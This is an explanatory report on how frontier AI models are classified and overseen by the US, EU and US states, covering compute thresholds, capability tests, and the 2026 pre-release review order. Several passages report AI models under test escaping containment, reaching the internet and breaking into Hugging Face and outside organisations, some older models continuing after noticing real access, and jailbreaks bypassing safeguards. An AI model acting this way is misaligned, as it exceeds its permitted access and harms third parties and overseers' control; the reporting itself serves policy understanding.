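# Disputes between frontier AI developers and governments over how advanced models are classified and overseen

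## What is in dispute and the terms needed to follow it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, able to write, program, reason and generate images. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have placed such models in special legal categories. The companies that train them, known as developers (EU law says "providers"), dispute which models belong in these categories, who decides whether a given model does, and what the government may then do.

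Definitions of a frontier model rely mainly on either the computing power used to develop it or its abilities. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that legislators favour computing power because it is easy to count and hard to fake. The EU's AI Act and the laws of California and New York rely mainly on this measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The US federal category of June 2026, the "covered frontier model", depends only on cyber capability. Because governments use different criteria, a model can fall inside one government's category and outside another's.

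The choice of test largely determines who decides whether a rule applies. A developer can count its own training operations and know in advance whether a rule based on them applies, but a rule based on a model's abilities requires someone to test the model and judge the results. For covered frontier models, the Director of the National Security Agency makes that judgment, relying on classified tests, under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

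The mildest power a government may use is to require information from developers. It may also test a model before release, delay the release, restrict who may use the model, or order the developer to withdraw it. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, counts government demands over release dates, access and restricted capabilities as a new constraint on developers, alongside chips, data and engineering talent. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), invites Congress to weigh that step against the administration's otherwise voluntary approach.

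### How developers build, release and test a model

A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called model weights. During training, the developer's computers run text and other data through the model, compare its predictions with the data, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a huge number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations is called the training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model.

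Developers release models in two main ways. With API access, customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use, change the safeguards or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. An order to withdraw a model can therefore end API access but does little about weights already in circulation. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed-weight models in ability.

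Developers use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for misuse after release. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so across many kinds of request. The safeguards help, but the same update found that sophisticated attackers could still bypass them around half the time when they had ten attempts.

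Before release, developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations. These measure whether a model gives meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether it can act on its own beyond human control. Testers often switch the safeguards off to learn what the model could do for someone who had got past them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) describes a recent case. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that this does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation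 or evade a capable security team.

A result like that has consequences only if someone has set a limit beforehand. At present, developers mostly set the limits themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy with its own capability thresholds, and each judges its own results against them. Outsiders also take part in testing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) with partners that included the US and UK government institutes.

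### The government bodies involved

Five public bodies recur in these disputes:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US military's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls, and can require a company to obtain a licence before it sends controlled technology abroad.
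- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, signs voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models by agreement with their developers.

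CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its parent agency, NIST (2025), announced the change to CAISI under President Donald Trump. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and standing.

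### US policy from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models above a set amount of training compute. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Anthropic and OpenAI's voluntary agreements to give NIST access to major new models before and after release survived, but the Congressional Research Service points out that they provided no public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

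The administration changed course because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs did not yet exist, and that similar abilities would soon spread to less careful actors. It instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws first. Organisations with this kind of early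 or exclusive access are now usually called trusted partners.

No government took part in that decision as a regulator, though Anthropic was in discussions with US officials. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* objected that the arrangement concentrated power and risk in one barely regulated company. It quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that "a private company now has incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" (attacks on flaws unknown to a program's makers) for almost every well-known software project. There was also far more to gain from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic suggested that an independent third-party body might eventually be better placed to do such work. In October 2026, Anthropic widened access by opening a three-tier programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models.

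The restriction gained little time. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos and the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same week. According to Axios, the companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the covered-frontier-model category and a voluntary pre-release review.

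### The testing incidents of summer 2026

Seven weeks after that order, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models and code. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

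The word "escaped", which headlines applied to both companies' models, fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's agent got onto the internet on its own. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left internet access open, although the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without access. Older Claude models carried on after gathering evidence that they had reached the real internet, while the newest stopped. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026) adds that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

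*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, August 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had also attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Moving the tests from companies to public bodies would therefore not by itself make them safe, and anyone who proposes more testing has to say how the testers will contain the models.

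The disclosures changed the politics more than the law. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition asking the US to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI did not, though he said the industry might have to slow down. House members had a bill ready within days that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. By November, 26 representatives, seven of them Republicans, had founded an AI safety caucus and cited the incidents as a reason, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising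 security concerns*.

### The basic case on each side

Developers rarely oppose all oversight. Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published agenda includes federal safety testing of frontier models, and that Anthropic's would have the government restrict access to deployed models that pose catastrophic risks. Their first priority is rules they can plan around. Earlier in 2026 the administration held back new models from both companies on national-security grounds, then let them go ahead once it was satisfied with assurances about safety. A company cannot design a model to meet a standard it learns only after the model is finished. Five Democratic senators who want permanent mandatory testing raised a similar concern, warning Trump that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" would make Chinese models look cheaper and more predictable,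 according to Mint's *Trump accuses Congress of seeking to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*. The framework for the new federal tests has not helped, because the White House finalised it in August and kept it from the public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month.

Speed matters to developers because a company that pauses alone may fall behind rivals with less regard for safety. This is also why some developers want rules that bind everybody. Developers also want to protect their trade secrets. A developer that submits a model for review may face questions about its architecture, training data and red-teaming results, and the Congressional Research Service warns that storing such details in federal systems could attract attackers. The June order provides for confidentiality and intellectual-property protection,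 but developers must trust the government to comply.

Governments start with the harm to people who never agreed to bear it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers risks from malicious use, risks from malfunction, and wider effects on work and human autonomy. US officials have concentrated on malicious use, especially cyberattacks. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids when he pressed the White House for more oversight (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). An intelligence agency may also know things about foreign attackers that a company does not, which is an argument for involving it in judging the risks.

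The incidents are the best evidence for the complaint about self-assessment. In September, ten House members from both parties pointed out that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. They told House leaders that Congress could not rely on "clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The companies can reply that they found and published their own failures, and that Anthropic did so by searching its records without a legal order. That is a fair point about their candour, but outsiders still cannot know what other companies have missed or kept quiet.

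The government is also divided. In August, Trump accused Congress of wanting to regulate the AI industry out of business, although his own administration had by then held back models made by two of the industry's leading companies. In the same week as the House letter, he called the fears about AI a "hoax".

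## Classifying models by the computing power used to train them

Most laws on frontier models classify them by training compute, and a legal duty or presumption applies to models above a set threshold. The EU AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). American laws generally set it ten times higher, at 10^26. People now dispute whether these thresholds still identify the right models, and Anthropic added to the doubts on 4 December 2026 by disclosing that most of its models from that year fell below the American threshold.

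### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A model's capabilities depend heavily on its size and the amount of its training data. Training compute, the number of operations used to train the model, combines the two because it normally grows in proportion to the number of parameters (the model's weights) multiplied by the number of training examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cite the convenience of this combined measure, but describe compute as "an imperfect proxy" for capability.

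Developers can also estimate how many operations a large training run will take before there is a model whose abilities they can test. They can do this because they reserve chips long before the run begins. EU law relies on this early estimate, which a provider should make before the main run starts and keep checking afterwards.

Training compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps universities and small companies outside the rules. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models. The EU threshold dates from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts the threshold at slightly under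 half of GPT-4's compute.

### The lines in law

| Law | Line | Test of cost or company size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Applies since August 2025 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 | None | Rescinded January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
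| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Signed as amended, March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Audits for large developers only | Signed July 2026 |

The legal effect of exceeding a computing threshold varies by jurisdiction. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", though the provider may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. In California, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, with no option for rebuttal, and anyone who has trained or begun to train one is a frontier developer. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer counts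 as "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, according to Rijo.

The 2023 order set a threshold of 10^26, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU also uses 10^23, but to indicate whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that Trump's order of June 2026 contains no compute figure.

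### Counting the operations

For many language models the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training a model on one token takes about six operations per parameter. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Models that use only some of them for each token need fewer operations.

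Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the US threshold. The developer can check the result against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. About 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, would finish this run in six weeks.

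Now suppose the developer spends another 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The total comes to 1.08 × 10^26, so the model is just above 10^26 if a law counts this later training, but well below it if the law counts only the initial training. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so this model is a frontier model there. EU law counts them as well, but the model had already crossed the EU threshold before the reinforcement learning began.

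When a total is this close to the threshold, the model's classification also depends on how accurately the developer counts. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the actual total behind an estimate of 1.08 × 10^26 could be anywhere from about 0.76 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^26.

The EU guidelines give detailed instructions on what belongs in the total. As a rule, providers include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That covers the operations used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), even for samples the developer threw away. It also covers the training of any older weights that the developer merged into the new model. Providers may leave out:

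- testing and red-teaming;
- synthetic data that anyone can obtain;
- failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching the staff better methods;
- the training of separate models used to score the main model's answers;
- the training of a stronger "parent" model from which the new one learned.

A company that adapts somebody else's model can become its provider under EU law, with a provider's duties. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute, which for the model above is more than 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and most fine-tuning uses far less compute.

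If the original developer keeps its total secret and the company adapting the model cannot estimate it, the one-third rule applies to the legal threshold instead, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. In the example, this makes the test about eleven times stricter for the company adapting the model.

### How a capable model can stay below the line

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold the most. If researchers find a way to reach the same ability with a third of the operations, the model in the example needs 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.08 × 10^26, so it no longer counts as a frontier model in California even though it is just as capable.

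Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this has already happened. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, some much less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, adds that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to algorithms and expected AI's growing role in algorithm research to speed it up. If Anthropic counts later training as SB 53 does, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under that law. Anthropic has a commercial reason to look efficient, and nobody outside the company can check the figures. But the disclosure is more credible because it also invites more regulation of Anthropic.

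More compute does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* observes that xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. The rivals had spent heavily on experiments to find good training recipes. Under the EU guidelines, experiments that only add to the staff's knowledge do not count towards any model's total, so a developer can use a great deal of computing power on research and still report a modest training run.

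Post-training, the training that follows the first long run, causes a related problem because a fairly small amount of it can greatly increase a model's abilities or remove its safeguards. California and the EU count the extra operations, but this helps only if there are many of them. An outside company that trains an open-weight model to stop refusing requests may need only a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below the EU's one-third threshold.

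A developer can get better answers from a trained model, without changing its weights, by letting it reason at length or by having it make several attempts and keeping the best. Training thresholds do not count these operations. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of undisclosed models from their test scores, but did not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because computing at the time of use can raise scores without any extra training.

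Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of private training text for a model a tenth of its size. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. If the small model trains on 15 trillion tokens in all, its training takes another 3.6 × 10^24. The total is 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold, because the larger model's own training does not count. The small model will probably be weaker than the larger one, but it may be far stronger than one would expect from that total.

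A single company cannot easily stay below the EU threshold by splitting up a model's training, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main run begins as work on the same model, including work that others do on its behalf. Two independent companies have more room to do this. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, and another adds 2.9 × 10^24, just under a third of that. The finished model has taken 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, yet neither company has crossed a threshold of its own. The Commission could still act if it noticed, since the one-third test is only indicative and it may designate models on other grounds.

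Under-reporting is hard to catch because the developer holds the records. Epoch AI tested its method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on outside estimates could therefore wrongly accuse a developer or fail to notice under-reporting. Inspecting chip records would work better, but it requires access to the company's systems.

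### Compute as a first screen

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these points. They argue that a threshold is a way to choose, with little effort, which models to test further, not a measure of risk. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) proposes a similar approach for the US federal review. She compares it with export controls, under which the government has long published figures such as encryption key lengths while keeping its assessment methods secret. With a public screen based on compute or capability, developers would likewise know whether to expect a review, while the tests themselves stayed classified.

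This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the second stage can exempt them. It does much less about capable models below the threshold, which never reach the second stage. EU law partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The state definitions depend on the threshold alone, so lawmakers have to move it or change the test when capable models fall below it.

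### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI's detailed list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 publicly known models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI could not confidently rule out 22 more. Only two models exceed 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch AI marks the Claude figure as speculative, and McCandlish's remark that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude is another reason to doubt it. A later Epoch AI summary names Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

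At that rate of growth, a fixed threshold soon covers many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its 2030 estimates ranged from 61 to 528, depending mainly on investment and on how many companies kept up with the leader. Its low scenario for 2027 was about 10 models. After Illinois signed its law in July 2026, Mondaq still found only a handful above the threshold, which looks closer to the low scenario than to the middle one. Secrecy may hide some models, but better algorithms may also have made such large training runs less necessary than the projection assumed.

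Forecasts are higher for the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise the threshold, partly to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated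 regulatory threshold a looming test*.

In the United States, Anthropic supported SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. That claim is hard to assess because the models involved were OpenAI's, and Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures.

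David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected on 30 November that a 10^25 line would burden smaller developers and favour laboratories with more money. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his claim that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line. Four days later, McCandlish's figures showed that this comparison is a poor guide to Claude. Limiting the rule to large developers would answer much of the objection about cost, provided the law defines "large" sensibly. But GPT-4 passed 10^25 in 2023, so Sacks still has a point that the line would cover many models that are now ordinary.

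### Alternatives to a fixed line

One option is to set the threshold relative to the leader, for example at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the leader, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, about 11 notable models a year use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030, while 235 are above a fixed threshold of 10^26 by then. The main argument against a relative threshold is that a model could be released from oversight because a competitor trained a bigger one, even though its abilities and the harm it could do stayed the same. Developers would also struggle to know whether their models were covered, because their rivals keep training compute secret. An efficient developer could also stay below a relative threshold as easily as a fixed one.

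Capability tests avoid that last problem. If the worry is that a model can break into computer networks, testers can try to make it do so, whatever it cost to train. The covered-frontier-model category of June 2026 takes this approach, which is the most direct. McCandlish argued that regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run. But testing happens late, after the developer has spent the money, and a poor test can miss an ability that users later find. Somebody must also decide which abilities matter. The European Commission considered it infeasible to list every capability that would make a model general-purpose, and chose compute instead. A narrow list, such as cyberattacks alone, is easier to test but leaves out other dangers.

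Lawmakers could also regulate the company, with duties that depend on its total spending on AI research, its computing power or its revenue, and that cover all its work on advanced models. The best argument for this is that much of developers' effort now goes into experiments, internal use and testing, which a rule about one model's training run barely covers. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release. A company-wide duty to contain tests and secure model weights would apply whatever the model's FLOP count, so a developer could not avoid it by making a single training run smaller.

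California and New York sort companies by revenue, but only after one of their models has crossed the compute line. A test based only on the company would drop the compute line, but a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its models. A large firm might train only harmless ones, while a small laboratory might distil a strong model cheaply or build one with better algorithms. Revenue also lags behind capability. California counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the test by using a small subsidiary. But an independent laboratory with excellent researchers and no sales would not count as large until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, however capable its first model was.

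## Pre-release review in the United States: secret tests and covered frontier models

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 defines covered frontier models by capability tests instead of training compute. The government keeps the tests secret and has not published the rules of the accompanying voluntary review. Outsiders rely mainly on the text of the order, press reports and remarks by participating companies.

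### What the order provides

Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to prepare a classified benchmark and a procedure for early access. The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which in practice means its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The Director of the NSA sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. Under the Federal Register text, the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

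The procedure for early access is voluntary. It allows a developer to:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- choose, together with the government, the trusted partners that will have early access.

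Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press summaries often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage. If a developer planned a public launch on 1 March and wanted partners to have the model for 13 days first, as they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a full 30-day review would have to start on 17 January, 43 days before the launch.

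The partner stage has the same defensive purpose as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. Section 2 of the order therefore directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse, run with industry, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

Section 3(c) bars officials from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This gives developers limited protection, because section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models, which Anthropic then withdrew. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue on the basis of section 3(c) alone.

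A developer can refuse to hand over a model but has no say over whether the NSA designates it a covered frontier model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." This applies most clearly to models already on the market, which the agency can test as any customer could. To test an unreleased model, the agency would normally need the developer's help. The order attaches no duty to the label, but officials could cite it when they use other powers, such as export controls.

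### How 90 days became 30

An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A version circulated in May asked for models 90 days before release and for regular updates on forthcoming ones. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* cites a CNN report that some of the companies wanted 14 days instead. A group of Republican politicians, by contrast, was pressing Trump to make "potentially dangerous" systems subject to government approval.

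Trump called off the signing ceremony in May hours before it was due to start, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June shortened the pre-release period to 30 days. David Sacks, who had reportedly led the resistance to the earlier text, called the change a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. The Business Software Alliance, a trade body for large software companies, also welcomed the voluntary and phased approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

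The length of the review period mattered so much because releases came close together. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. Under a 90-day rule, it would have had to hand over Astra by 5 June, nearly five weeks before the public could use GPT-5.6. A developer can fit a 30-day review alongside its own final tests much more easily. But Sacks's claim holds only if the developer has a nearly finished model a month before release and the reviewers find nothing that takes long to fix.

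### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government started restricting releases before it had written its framework. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the request said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

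OpenAI's results partly support that comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of software exploitation while generating about a third as much text. However, when OpenAI set Sol to attack the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but never assembled a complete working one by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the top cyber level in its safety policy.

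The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them, and that OpenAI had expected a staged release but nothing so strict. OpenAI's public statement was milder, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI had merely passed on a list. However, McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman's remark is probably the better guide to the government's role, since OpenAI still needed the government's goodwill when it wrote the public statement.

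CAISI then examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer the agency's questions. On 7 July the administration gave OpenAI what a source called a green light, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official rejected the source's description: "No such permission is required or granted."

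Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly. Without a list of the changes, nobody outside the talks can judge whether 13 days of restricted access made the model safer. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

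### Who becomes a trusted partner

In April Anthropic alone chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, whereas under the order the developer and the government choose together. By early August roughly 100 organisations had access under the informal arrangements, according to De Mooy, who does not name the models. The government had published no criteria for inclusion. De Mooy calls the list an industrial policy without accountability and warns that researchers, smaller firms and civil-society groups will never be able to negotiate a place on it.

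Government involvement can help because officials may know which water utility or hospital network is most exposed, and they have less reason than a developer to favour the developer's best customers. But early access is commercially valuable. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that the order could create a tier of companies with preferential access to the most capable models. A bank that can use a model to search its software for flaws weeks before its competitors can has a security advantage, and perhaps a broader one, since the same model also writes code and analyses documents.

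The selection could also become political. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that it could be weaponised against companies in conflict with the administration. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines the government secretly granting early access to the Republican National Committee and refusing it to the Democratic one. Nobody has shown that officials have picked partners this way, but the objection is that it would be hard to find out if they had.

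In August it was also unclear whether any allied government could qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond. The question matters to both because their hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones.

### The framework of August 2026

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August it briefed invited companies, leaving others uncertain about the framework. Fortune (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present.

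Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, drawn from people who had heard the briefings. In this account, a covered frontier model is a closed model that has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Its definition is broader than the order's, which mentions only cyber capabilities, because helping with biological weapons would also be a national-security risk. It is also narrower, because it excludes open-weight models, however capable.

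Because "state of the art" is undefined, a company near the top cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, which makes planning difficult. The term might mean only the best model, or every model within a few months of it. If the threshold moves with the leaders, a developer could start training a model that would be covered and finish with one that is not, because a rival had overtaken it. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to stay outside the framework.

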